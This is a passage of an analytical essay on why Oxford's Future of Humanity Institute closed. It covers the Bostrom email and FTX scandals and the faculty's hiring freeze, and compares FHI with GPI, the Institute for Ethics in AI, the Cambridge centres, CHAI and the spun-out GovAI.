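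Torres found the email. Bostrom heard that someone was searching the list's archive and published it himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he wrote that he completely repudiated it, that it had never accurately represented his views and that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He called unequal access to education, nutrition and health care deeply unfair, and said it sometimes led to differences in cognitive ability. He left it to experts whether genes also played a role in differences between groups. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", though he favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening.

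Some of FHI's staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member told Ough it was "insensitive". Effective altruists were divided. A Black commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* wrote that the events had slightly raised their opinion of Bostrom, because he had not compromised his intellectual honesty.

Torres and other critics saw the 1996 email and the apology as evidence that a eugenic outlook lay behind longtermism. FHI's early work on human enhancement made the charge easier to believe. But one man's email is poor evidence of what motivates a movement, especially one that began by focusing on global poverty.

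Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quoted a Black student at Oxford who was frightened that someone with such views could have taught her and felt that the department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. The University told Cherwell that it was investigating and that it condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". On 13 January the Faculty stated that it does not moderate its members' opinions but expects certain standards of behaviour. Its board rejected the email's views and language.

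This position was defensible, because a department must protect free expression and assure its students that it will treat them fairly. It was also awkward, since Bostrom had written the email years before he worked at Oxford and the University had publicly condemned its contents before the investigation was over.

The investigation ended in Bostrom's favour on 10 August 2023. In the extract he published, Oxford accepted his apology as sincere and welcomed the reflection he had begun. The extract omits part of the text and doesn't cover FHI's future.

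### The collapse of FTX

Two months before the email became public, FHI had already lost standing because of its ties to effective altruism. By Ough's account, in the summer of 2022 it seemed that every other person at Trajan House, including FHI staff, was travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX from there and was planning to give very large sums to longtermist causes. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. Lewis Hammond remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant".

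A second very rich donor must have looked like a way out to an institute that could barely hire. Then FTX collapsed, and millions of people turned out to have been swindled. Ough writes that the deceit tarnished Bankman-Fried's allies, including FHI. He doesn't accuse anyone at FHI of knowing about the fraud, but the affair showed what a university risks when its researchers become close to a donor.

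### Whether the scandals closed FHI

Neither scandal can explain the freeze, which began about two years before FTX collapsed. The Faculty's review in early 2022, as jtm remembered it, also came before both scandals.

The email could have influenced the decision not to renew the remaining contracts, which the Faculty made in late 2023, only a few months after Bostrom returned to his duties. Bostrom says Oxford denied this. But a university would have good legal reasons not to say it had closed an institute over a matter on which it had just cleared the director, so the denial is some, but not strong, evidence against a link.

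The scandals probably did more harm by putting off FHI's potential allies. Its senior staff were looking for a new home in the Faculty of Physics or one of the colleges, and a host that was undecided in 2021 had much more reason to refuse in 2023. The suspension also left FHI without a negotiator for up to seven months, which the University could have avoided by appointing an acting director.

After FHI closed, Ord told colleagues at a pub gathering that its end had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. That seems a fair description of the situation in 2023. By then the institute was small and had few defenders left in Oxford.

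### Oversight without a hiring ban

Few would deny that Oxford had the authority to control FHI's appointments. But even people who accept everything above about a university's responsibilities can object that a general freeze was a bad way to correct any of the faults that might have justified it.

If the Faculty was worried about poor supervision, it could have required a named senior supervisor for every new junior post. Instead, the hiring freeze kept FHI from adding senior people as well as junior ones. If the problem was Bostrom's management, the University could have made further growth conditional on appointing a second director, which some of FHI's own staff wanted. And if the University feared that one donor had too much influence, the fundraising freeze made little sense, because it kept FHI from seeking other donors and made it even more dependent on the one it had.

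Scholarly standards are the weakest justification. Oxford has never publicly criticised FHI's research. Some philosophers in the Faculty may have shared Cremer's low opinion of it, but Oxford could have dealt with poor work in an ordinary way, by asking outside experts to review FHI's publications and showing the institute the results.

The University may have had private reasons that would make the freeze look proportionate, and it could not have discussed individual employees in public. But it could have told FHI's staff what the institute had to change before hiring could resume. Former staff have described years of restrictions and negotiations, but none has mentioned being told this.

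## How other institutes fared with their universities

Several institutes resembled FHI in their host, subject or funding, and their histories help show whether FHI's end was likely from the start. The closest comparisons are two other donor-funded institutes in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which were growing as FHI began to shrink.

### The Global Priorities Institute

In the LessWrong discussion *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, the writer gwern said the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was probably the closest thing to FHI that Oxford still had. GPI opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and another £2 million promised by two private philanthropists, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Its founding director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosophy professor. Its early research focused on longtermism, and it shared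 a funder, a movement and much of its outlook with FHI.

Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also had the same employer as those at FHI. GPI's job advert *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, from 2020, was for a post of one or two years in the Faculty of Philosophy, and its *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* was for a four-year post there. These adverts are evidence against the suggestion, made in the forum discussion with jtm, that GPI had avoided the Faculty. Its researchers would have needed the same kinds of approval as FHI's.

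The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) kept getting those approvals. Its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* records four new postdoctoral researchers in autumn 2020, two in economics and two in philosophy. That autumn, around the time FHI's freeze began, GPI also ran searches that led to contracts for three more philosophers, who arrived between August 2021 and January 2022. By then it had 15 full-time researchers. It made further appointments in 2023 and 2024, including some in psychology. When its research manager resigned in 2021, GPI planned to hire a successor, whereas FHI had only a part-time administrator on loan after Tanya Singh left.

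Sandberg says FHI found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments from disciplines that belonged to other faculties. GPI offered its senior economics fellowships in partnership with Oxford's Department of Economics and based them in the Manor Road Building, away from the Faculty. Economists could then help judge candidates, which philosophers might have struggled to do alone. The arrangement may not have been easy, since GPI still took almost three years to bring in its first two full-time postdoctoral economists. But it shows that the Faculty could employ people from other disciplines when another department took part. It is unknown whether FHI ever proposed something similar for its political scientists or biosecurity researchers.

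GPI was also much more like an ordinary philosophy department. In 2020-21 it ran three online workshops that drew 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside the institute, and it awarded one doctoral scholarship in philosophy and one in economics. Its researchers wrote seven working papers that year, submitted seven to leading journals and had two accepted. FHI had published far more in its first two years with fewer people, so if GPI's output helped it with the Faculty, it was probably because of the kind of work and where it appeared. GPI's staff published in journals that Oxford philosophers would have recognised, such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*.

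In its plans for 2022, GPI warned of the opposite danger, that its research could become too "ivory-tower" and serve mainstream academia at the expense of people deciding where to give money. FHI's leaders would probably have seen this as a drawback of fitting in at a university.

The Global Priorities Institute's advisers may have helped too. *Our team*, from early 2025, lists a board that included Jeff McMahan, who held Oxford's senior chair in moral philosophy, and John Broome, who had held it before him. They could have vouched for the institute to any administrator or head of department who had doubts about it.

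The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) received this treatment while being open about its links to effective altruism. It asked longlisted candidates for the post advertised in its *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy 2021* to fill in a questionnaire about their interest in effective altruism and global priorities research. The Faculty would probably not have let GPI select staff this way if it wanted to keep the movement out, so it is unlikely to have restricted FHI simply because it disliked the movement or its donors.

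### Why GPI closed

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI. In a short history on its website, the institute describes its publications, workshops and training programmes and says it expects other researchers to continue its work, but it gives no reason for closing. Oxford has not given a reason either, and there is no public evidence of a dispute with the Faculty.

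Some of GPI's difficulties were visible beforehand. Greaves stopped directing it in 2022, and an economist, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, was acting director until Eva Vivalt took over in 2023. Vivalt, also an economist, was on leave from the University of Toronto but still had to teach there. When the Global Priorities Institute (2024) published new research agendas in November 2024, Vivalt commented that she had resigned for personal reasons and that the philosopher Adam Bales would be acting director. GPI entered its last year without a permanent director, and nobody has reported whether it tried to find one.

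Money is another possible reason. A commenter called lilly asked how GPI could broaden its research when its budget seemed to be shrinking. She had noticed that Open Philanthropy made grants of about $3 million roughly every six months between August 2022 and October 2023, then listed none for a year. According to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* (2023), the last of these was two grants worth £2,395,000 for operational costs, made through the University and an outside charity. She also had the impression that GPI had paused postdoctoral hiring.

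Vivalt agreed that the funding environment was "not as free as it was previously", but called the rest of the picture misleading. GPI had other funders, she wrote, and a grant could pay for work many years ahead. She said GPI had skipped that year's doctoral fellowship mainly because running it took too much of its researchers' time. lilly accepted the correction and apologised. Vivalt was in a much better position to know the accounts, so the gap in Open Philanthropy's published grants is weak evidence that GPI ran out of money. Her account doesn't rule out a shortage in 2025, after she had left.

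Vivalt's description of GPI's strategy suggests a third possibility, that an institute might decide its job is done. She wanted GPI to support a network of academics at other universities, and took the amount of research already under way there as a sign that the field had matured. But she was explaining a research agenda, and did not suggest that GPI planned to close.

barkbellowroar, who raised the closure on the Effective Altruism Forum in *barkbellowroar's quick takes*, suggested that effective altruism no longer had a place at the University, a significant change after the collapse of FTX. Another commenter pointed to a group working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. barkbellowroar agreed that this group included a few people once affiliated with FHI but said it had no direct tie to the movement. Nobody in the discussion knew why GPI had closed.

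The evidence doesn't support the idea that Oxford got rid of FHI, a difficult institute, and then GPI, a more cooperative one. GPI could hire for years while FHI could not, and an institute can close for lack of a director, money or purpose while on good terms with its university. GPI's closure does show that good relations with a host, if GPI had them, are not enough to make a donor-funded institute permanent.

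### The Institute for Ethics in AI

The Faculty of Philosophy's other new institute, the Institute for Ethics in AI, started very differently, with a gift to Oxford from Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the private equity firm Blackstone. Oxford announced the £150 million gift in June 2019, and most of it was for a large new humanities building. The Faculty describes the institute as part of the Faculty and dates its launch to February 2021.

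Oxford was therefore building up one privately funded AI institute in the Faculty just as FHI lost the ability to hire. Birkbeck, in *Oxford Launches Institute for Ethics in AI with Team of Philosophers*, lists the initial academic team, which Oxford announced in September 2020, as seven philosophers: three professors, two postdoctoral fellows and two graduate students. The first director, John Tasioulas, was a professor of ethics and legal philosophy.

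The overlap in dates makes it less likely that the Faculty had no capacity for new appointments in late 2020. But three professors and two postdocs take much less work to administer than an institute of 40 people, and the Faculty had over a year to prepare for them after the announcement. The new professors added to the Faculty's administration, but unlike FHI, they also helped with its ordinary work if they taught and supervised students, as Oxford professors normally do.

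The Institute for Ethics in AI doesn't show that FHI's research could have continued in a more acceptable form. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion saw some overlap in scope between the two, but could think of many ideas and papers from FHI that had affected their thinking and none from the newer institute. The comparison is a little unfair, since FHI had existed for 19 years and the newer institute for only three. Still, the newer institute mostly asked how people should use and govern AI, which moral and political philosophers already knew how to approach, while FHI had to persuade people that some of its questions were worth asking.

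### The Uehiro institute

The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which once shared offices with FHI, is the oldest of the Oxford institutes compared here and predates FHI. Its first director was Julian Savulescu, the philosopher who told Bostrom about James Martin's plans. The Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese charity, has supported the centre for more than 20 years, and with its further support the centre has become the Uehiro Oxford Institute.

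In *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*, Oxford's Humanities Division credits Roger Crisp with leading the institute through this change and announces that Thomas Douglas will become interim director on 1 October 2026. Both are professors of philosophy at Oxford. The Division, which is the level above the Faculty, is running the search for a permanent director. This may mean that the institute now answers to the Division, although one search is weak evidence. Sandberg complained that FHI depended on a faculty, so it would be useful to know whether the Uehiro institute has moved up a level and, if so, why.

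The Uehiro Centre lasted despite its provocative ideas. Savulescu's best-known argument is that parents who can choose between embryos have a moral reason to pick the one likely to have the best life. Many people find that as disturbing as anything FHI published. But he made the argument as moral philosophers usually do, in papers that their peers could attack. The centre also had one patient donor, while FHI relied for much of its history on grants that lasted only a few years.

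### The Cambridge centres

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge worked on the same subject as FHI but had a very different kind of leadership. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. Price and Rees were eminent professors, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the centre from day to day, was much less senior. He had managed FHI's relations with Oxford, and Vision's *Artificial Intelligence* introduced him in 2018 as CSER's executive director.

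Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2024 that he had taken the job somewhat reluctantly, with Bostrom's encouragement. He was nowhere near being a professor, so Cambridge would never have allowed him the role Bostrom had at Oxford. He had to work with a senior board of professors, most of whom were not involved in the field and saw it quite differently from him. The founder who agreed with him most, whom he didn't name, chose not to help run the centre, for what he considered good reasons.

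By 2015 he had realised that this might limit his influence over the centre's ideas and strategy. He talked to Bostrom about resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him that he could do the most good by staying. He now thinks that if he had wanted to carry out his own vision, he should have continued academic research, become a professor and started something smaller a little later.

His second Cambridge centre was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in 2016 and studies the effects of AI. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave it £10 million over ten years, while CSER drew on a wider range of donors and research grants. Price was CFI's first academic director. Ó hÉigeartaigh developed one of several programmes there, so he had even less say over the centre as a whole.

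Both centres began inside Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, which exists to bring disciplines together. Unlike the Faculty of Philosophy, it had no teaching of its own to staff and no single discipline's standards to apply. A biologist or lawyer at CSER was not an outsider in the department in the way FHI's non-philosophers were.

In 2023 Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became CSER's director, so a professor then ran the centre day to day. That year Cambridge also brought CSER, CFI and a third centre together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. An institute with several centres can share administrators among them and may be less exposed to the loss of one grant. This matters for CFI, because a ten-year grant that began in 2016 would run out in about 2026.

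### Did the Cambridge centres give up their independence?

Oliver Habryka thinks they did, and that they have done more harm than good as a result. If he is right, FHI gained something valuable by quarrelling with Oxford, and a more diplomatic FHI might have survived but not been worth having.

Ó hÉigeartaigh denied that CSER and CFI had been bad for the world, though he said they differed a good deal from what he would have built, probably for better in some ways and for worse in others. He also admitted making some wrong decisions about ideas and strategy. But he did not go through the centres' record, and he said he was somewhat constrained in what he could say about them. As a long-serving member of both, he had an interest in defending them. Habryka gave a general verdict, with little evidence about particular research.

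Part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's account supports Habryka. A board of professors from outside the field restricted what he could do while running CSER, and he considered leaving over it. This was a loss of control without any freeze or open conflict. However, the board was part of CSER's design from the beginning, and Ó hÉigeartaigh described a shared project in which he had one voice among many, rather than an independent centre taken over by officials.

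It also matters whom an institute should be independent from. Habryka was concerned with pressure from universities, while Cremer and Kemp worried more about pressure from donors and the small group of people who shared the donors' views. When he and Cremer published their attack on the field's main assumptions, Kemp was at CSER, whose founders included Tallinn, one of the field's best-known donors. A critic of effective altruism could see the paper as proof that CSER had the independence that mattered, from its donors. Habryka might see it as a sign that the centre had strayed from its purpose. Both judgements depend on whether Cremer and Kemp were right, which the centres' survival doesn't show.

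### Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, is a donor-funded institute led by an established professor in an existing university discipline. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor of computer science and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded it in 2016 to study how to make AI systems safe and beneficial. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.6 million that year. Nobody has reported a hiring freeze there. Russell could recruit doctoral students in computer science, whose work his colleagues could judge in the usual way, and he had built his reputation long before he turned to the risks of AI.

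### The cases compared

The table compares the size of each Oxford institute with the 41.1 full-time academics that the Faculty of Philosophy employed on University funds in 2018/19. The comparison uses all of FHI's staff at its peak, GPI's researchers in 2021, and the first professors and postdocs at the Institute for Ethics in AI.

| Institute | Leader's academic standing | Size relative to host | Staff in the host's discipline | Form of funding | Outcome |
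|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford professor | About the same | Minority | Short-term gifts and grants, later mostly from one foundation | Hiring freeze from 2020, closed in April 2024 |
| GPI | Oxford professor until 2022, then acting or visiting directors | Just over a third | 9 of 16 researchers in early 2025 | Grants from one foundation and private donors | Hired during FHI's freeze, closed in July 2025 for unknown reasons |
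| Institute for Ethics in AI | Professor | About an eighth | All of the first team | Share of one very large gift | Launched in 2021, no reported freeze |
| Uehiro institute | Oxford professors | Unknown | Mostly philosophers | Long-term support from one foundation | Active in 2026 |
| CSER | Executive director without a chair, under a senior board, then a professor | No single department as host | Mixed disciplines | Several donors and research grants | Joined a larger Cambridge institute in 2023 |
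| CFI | Professor | No single department as host | Mixed disciplines | Ten-year grant from one charity | Joined the same institute in 2023 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley professor | Small part of a large department | Mostly computer scientists | Foundation grants | No reported freeze |

GPI and the Institute for Ethics in AI are evidence against the broadest version of the suffocation view, in which Oxford's bureaucracy makes this kind of institute impossible. The Faculty employed researchers on donors' money throughout the freeze. Both cases are consistent with the narrower charge that somebody at Oxford was hostile to FHI, but equally with FHI having been unusually hard to deal with.

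The view that the organisations were badly matched has the most support. As far as their sizes are known, the institutes at Oxford and Berkeley with no known conflict were all smaller relative to their hosts than FHI was. They also had more staff in the host's discipline. The Cambridge centres did not have to fit into a single discipline. GPI is a partial exception because seven of its 16 researchers worked outside philosophy, though five of the seven were economists and GPI partnered with the economics department.

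The evidence that FHI mishandled relations with its host is weaker. GPI got on better in the same Faculty with different people in charge, but almost nothing is known about how those people dealt with the Faculty's administrators. A professorship was not enough to secure good relations, since Bostrom had one. The difference may lie in how colleagues regard the professor.

CSER is the strongest example for people who think a university should have real control over its institutes. Its senior board provided outside scrutiny from the start, without Cambridge having to impose a freeze. Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience shows that this arrangement also had drawbacks for the person trying to lead the research.

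Seven cases are far too few to say which difference mattered most. The table compares four features of each institute besides its outcome, and even if each feature could take only two values, such as large or small, there would be 16 possible combinations. Several differences also occur together. FHI was the largest relative to its host, the only one hosted by a single department whose discipline most of the institute's staff did not share, and the only one with a well-documented history of quarrels over procedure. Any of these, or all of them together, could have caused the freeze. Separating their effects would require cases such as a very large institute of philosophers in the Faculty, or a small institute of engineers whose director got on well with everyone.

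FHI itself in 2011 comes close to the second of these. It was small and interdisciplinary, with Bostrom already in charge, and its problems with the Faculty's head of administration eased once Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him every month. This is the only comparison with the same director and host. It suggests that an odd mix of disciplines was manageable at that size, but it can't show whether the same approach would have worked for 40 people.

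The evidence is also uneven. Former FHI staff have written and spoken at length about their troubles, while the people who ran GPI have said almost nothing in public about theirs, and Ó hÉigeartaigh does not feel free to discuss Cambridge fully. Some institutes that seem to have got on well with their universities may have had disputes that were less public.

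## Support charities, changes of host and spin-outs

FHI's staff and donors also looked for ways around the Faculty. They set up a charity to support the institute, talked to possible new hosts within the university and discussed leaving Oxford. FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left in 2021.

### What an outside charity can do

A support charity is a separate nonprofit that raises money, hires people or buys services for a university institute. Suppose FHI needed a programmer for six months. If Oxford hired one, the post would have to go through the University's full recruitment procedure. With a support charity, it could go like this:

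1. A donor gives the money to the charity, so it never enters Oxford's accounts.
2. The charity's trustees check that the project fits the charity's own purposes.
3. The charity picks a programmer, agrees a fee and signs the contract.
4. The programmer works with FHI's researchers, and the charity pays the bills.

The charity could buy computers, book a venue or pay an editor in the same way. But the programmer would not be an Oxford employee. A charity can't approve a University post, renew a researcher's University contract, admit a doctoral student or give anyone an Oxford title. Oxford also still decides who may use its offices and computer systems. A support charity is therefore very useful to an institute whose host is slow, but much less useful if the host has stopped the institute from hiring.

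The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity founded in 2017, specialises in providing free services to university research groups, such as hiring assistants and buying equipment. It has worked with FHI and the centres at Cambridge and Berkeley. A charity that serves several institutes can keep staff and procedures ready, so the institutes don't each have to build their own.

The Forethought Foundation, which promoted academic research on how to do the most good, was close to GPI. One forum participant believed, probably wrongly, that Forethought helped GPI bypass the Faculty, and also thought that FHI was trying to do the same. Forethought could pay for people and projects around GPI, but it could not appoint University researchers. It has since become a separate organisation that works mainly on advanced AI.

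Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, supported both Oxford institutes, FHI and GPI. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report* (2023), the charity shared offices with them, advised them and sometimes joined its donors in making grants to them. Open Philanthropy sent its £2,395,000 for GPI's operational costs through both the charity and the University, an arrangement that lets a donor send each payment to the organisation best able to spend it. The grant entry doesn't show how the money was split.

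Open Philanthropy sent FHI $400,000 through the charity for administration and $3,121,861 through Oxford for early-career researchers. The larger sum was for people Oxford would have to employ, so the freeze could block it. It is also unclear how much help the smaller sum bought. After Tanya Singh left, the only operational support jtm noticed came from the Faculty, which even handled jtm's resignation.

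### What became of the Future of Humanity Foundation

FHI also had its own charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation. Its founders incorporated it on 25 March 2020, some months before the freeze, so they can't have created it in response. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Future of Humanity Foundation*, lists two main purposes: supporting projects on civilisation's long-term survival and flourishing, and supporting FHI's charitable work. The charity could make grants, provide services and sponsor research.

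Bostrom chaired its board of five trustees. The others were Singh; the donor Jaan Tallinn; Nick Beckstead, a former FHI researcher who was then working at Open Philanthropy; and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. They had excellent contacts among donors, but only Bostrom and Singh worked at Oxford, so the rest of the Faculty had nobody on the board. A trustee whom the Faculty trusted might have made the charity look less like a way to escape its control.

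The Commission registered the charity on 23 November 2020, around the time the freeze began. This was too late for Jan Kulveit's team, which had needed a charity to receive its forecasting grant that summer. Earlier registration might not have helped either, because the funder would still have had to vet the Foundation.

In the year to March 2022 the Foundation received about £270,000 and spent about £73,000, enough to employ little more than one postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's rates. FHI was then in the middle of the freeze and badly needed outside help. jtm, who joined FHI in October 2021, never heard anything about the Foundation while working there.

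The Foundation filed its accounts for that year in January 2023 and has apparently filed none since. In May 2026 the Charity Commission's *Governance Future of Humanity Foundation* still listed it as a registered charity, but its reporting was 850 days overdue, which means it had not filed accounts even for the year to March 2023. Bostrom's suspension may have interrupted its work, but he had returned more than five months before those accounts were due.

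Without later accounts, there is no public record of what happened to the roughly £200,000 that the Foundation received but did not spend in 2021-22. Late accounts are not evidence of misuse, and the trustees could have properly spent the money on research outside FHI, which the charity's purposes allowed. But after FHI closed, the Foundation existed mainly on paper, and there is little sign that it ever did much for the institute.

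### FHI's rescue plans

According to Ough, FHI's senior staff discussed several ways to save the institute in its last years. They considered giving its management to a chief executive, joining a college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the University. None of these plans succeeded.

Appointing a chief executive would have let FHI keep the same host and Bostrom keep control of the research. It would also have addressed the main complaints about his management. During the freeze, however, FHI could have hired an outsider only if the Faculty approved a new post, and it would have had to offer a salary on Oxford's scale. Promoting someone already at FHI would have been easier, but they would still have needed enough authority to overrule Bostrom on how FHI treated the University.

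Joining a college would have been a bigger change. A college is independent, so it could have employed FHI's researchers under its own rules without asking the Faculty. But it would also have become responsible for a group on short contracts, their donors and their public reputation. Any philosophers among its fellows might have shared the Faculty's opinion of FHI. Ough does not name a college that considered joining with FHI, so the idea may never have become a formal proposal.

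The plan to join Physics got as far as discussions with the faculty. Some of FHI's work would have fitted in well. For example, Sandberg describes research with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand on whether particle accelerators could destroy the planet. They pointed out that when a risk assessment gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the assessment contains a mistake may be much larger. Earlier assessments of accelerators had not dealt with this properly.

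But physicists would have been no better than philosophers at judging a political scientist or a biosecurity researcher. FHI would also have had the same employer, pay scales and central offices. In Physics, it would have gained a larger administrative staff and a chance to work with people with whom its relations were not already strained.

Someone at Oxford seems to have considered FHI's options too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *FHI has shut down yesterday* wrote that, before the controversy over Bostrom's email, they were consulted for a review of FHI's position within Oxford and of "various options". This may have been the review that jtm remembered from early 2022. If so, that review was meant to do more than find fault with FHI, and Oxford may not yet have decided to close the institute. Nobody has published the options or explained why the University chose none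 of them in time.

### The Oxford Martin School as a host

The Oxford Martin School looks like a better fit for FHI than a college or Physics. Sandberg recalls that FHI's job within the School was to look for long-term issues beyond the specific topics of the other institutes there. Under its director, Ian Goldin, the School also wanted researchers to have an answer to "so what?", meaning how their work could change the world. That was much closer to FHI's idea of good research than publishing papers in philosophy journals.

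The School had already taken on one line of research that began in a programme connected with FHI. After Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how many jobs automation might put at risk, the work continued in the School's programme on technology and employment. FHI also handed its research on insurance to the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford. These moves were relatively simple because each involved one subject and a host that already had a use for it. FHI as a whole worked on subjects ranging from pandemics to extraterrestrial intelligence, so finding it a new host would have been much harder.

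Ord now works on AI governance at the School, whose programme in the field includes a few other people with past ties to FHI. Oxford therefore still has AI governance researchers after GovAI left in 2021, but they work in a different part of the University. This fits Oxford's statement that researchers elsewhere would probably continue FHI's work.

The Oxford Martin School might not have taken all of FHI. It stopped funding the institute in 2015, although the two kept close research links. Even while the School was paying, the Faculty ran FHI's accounts and helped choose its staff. The School would have had to take over those jobs in a full transfer, and Ough does not mention the School among the hosts that FHI considered.

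### Why GovAI left Oxford

GovAI had moved before. It says it grew out of a research group that started at Yale in 2016 and a programme that started at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded the centre in its later form in 2018, as part of FHI.

Sandberg writes that GovAI left Oxford "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the Faculty's administration had imposed. When GovAI announced the move, it gave a different immediate cause. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the University told the centre that he could not hold both posts and that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment there. GovAI decided to become an independent nonprofit.

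GovAI also gave longer-standing reasons in the announcement. It had already considered setting up a nonprofit because it expected "much lower administrative overhead" and more room to expand. Most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so it needed Oxford less than a group whose members all worked there.

The accounts are compatible. Ben Garfinkel, who became acting director, wrote in his review of 2021 that leaving Oxford had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and planning new programmes. FHI's staff complained of restrictions in these areas, so his review supports Sandberg's account. Neither the announcement nor the review mentions the freeze, but GovAI had good reason to be tactful, because several of the people it wanted to involve, including Ord and Garfinkel, still worked at FHI and needed the University's permission to take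 part.

Sandberg leaves out the DeepMind job. Most likely, Dafoe's offer forced a decision and the restrictions made independence more attractive. The University's refusal seems to have had little to do with the Faculty's quarrel with FHI. GovAI does not report Oxford's reason, but a university might well refuse to let someone direct research on regulating AI companies while working for one.

A commenter on the announcement raised the same problem. GovAI still planned to have Dafoe as a co-leader, which the commenter thought would create a severe conflict of interest in anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, on regulation. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would stay out of those decisions, and that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. By the time GovAI relaunched, Garfinkel was in charge and Dafoe had become its president, an advisory role.

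### GovAI since the move

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an established charity, became its temporary fiscal sponsor, receiving its money and providing the legal structure it lacked. GovAI stayed in the same building as FHI, and Garfinkel kept his FHI fellowship. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 2025 was its first full year as an independent organisation. That April it moved from Oxford to King's Cross in London.

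The annual report gives most of the figures below. Those for fellows and spending in 2024 are estimates from the growth rates it reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at year end | About 30 | 40 | At least 46 from January |
| Research team at year end | 11 | 17 | 21 to 26 |
| Three-month fellows | About 36 | 81 | About 100 |
| Fellowship applications | 9,700 | 18,000 | Not given |
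| Spending | About $6 million | $11.9 million | Not given |

The director's introduction to the same report puts the number of fellows in 2025 at 74, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

GovAI, once part of FHI, is now as large as FHI was at its peak, although its 40 staff include people in visiting posts. In 2025 it spent about twice the maximum yearly average FHI could have received from Open Philanthropy's 2018 award. Its funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. It also supported 15 visiting researchers on one-year posts as "Research Scholars", the name FHI had used for the programme it could no longer fill in January 2021.

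Much of GovAI's work in 2025 was for governments and AI companies. Its researchers asked specialists and forecasters how AI might affect the risk of epidemics, and found that language models already had abilities that the experts had not expected until after 2030. Another team ran a randomised trial of legal work in which AI tools increased productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks. Markus Anderljung, a senior researcher, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. For 2026, GovAI planned a larger presence in Washington and new research on military uses of AI and on the automation of AI research.

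GovAI is a favourable case, though, because it was already FHI's largest team and demand for research on its subject grew enormously after it left. A government that has to regulate AI has an obvious use for GovAI's research, but not for Sandberg's work on the physical limits of advanced civilisations. GovAI's success shows that a mature part of FHI could do well on its own. It is much weaker evidence that FHI could have left as a whole, or that a new institute with no reputation, working on strange questions, could manage without a university.

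### The gains and losses of leaving

The clearest gain from independence is control over hiring. An independent organisation can decide on a post, set the salary and choose the person without a faculty panel. It can also start programmes quickly. GovAI opened a fellowship in Washington in 2025, in addition to its British one.

GovAI still needed administrators after it left Oxford. In 2025 it named 11 new operations staff, including two hiring specialists, an office manager and a general counsel. In 2018/19 the Faculty of Philosophy had only 8.6 full-time equivalent non-academic staff on University funds to support all its teaching and research. The comparison is rough, because Oxford's central offices also did some of this work and several of GovAI's recruits were assistants to its leaders. Still, it suggests that a fast-growing group of about 40 people can use a lot of administrative help,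 which makes the Faculty's difficulty in serving FHI more plausible.

Donors pay for that help in full. About a fifth of GovAI's 2025 spending, roughly $2.4 million, went on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. A university could have provided a building and absorbed part of the cost, as universities usually do with charitable grants. An institute that leaves may also have to raise its money again, because gifts to an Oxford institute belong to the University.

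The academic losses vary in importance. GovAI can't award degrees, so it can't train doctoral students as FHI did, and a three-month fellowship is a poor substitute for a doctorate. Job security is less of a loss, since most of FHI's researchers had fixed-term contracts. Visas were a manageable problem, since GovAI's staff costs included them. Losing Oxford's name did not put off applicants, whose numbers nearly doubled in 2025, though by then GovAI had a reputation of its own.

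Academic colleagues are harder to replace. An independent group can still publish in journals, as GovAI's researchers do, but nobody from another discipline has to approve its appointments, and it has less contact with people who think its whole subject is a mistake. FHI's staff found such people frustrating, though they may be useful to a group whose funders and staff largely agree with one another.

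Independence from a university can also bring an institute closer to companies and funders. When GovAI relaunched, its advisory board had five members: Dafoe, who worked at DeepMind; Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board; Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, one of GovAI's funders; and Ord. They knew a lot about AI companies, which is useful to a group that studies them, but few were independent of both the companies and GovAI's funders.

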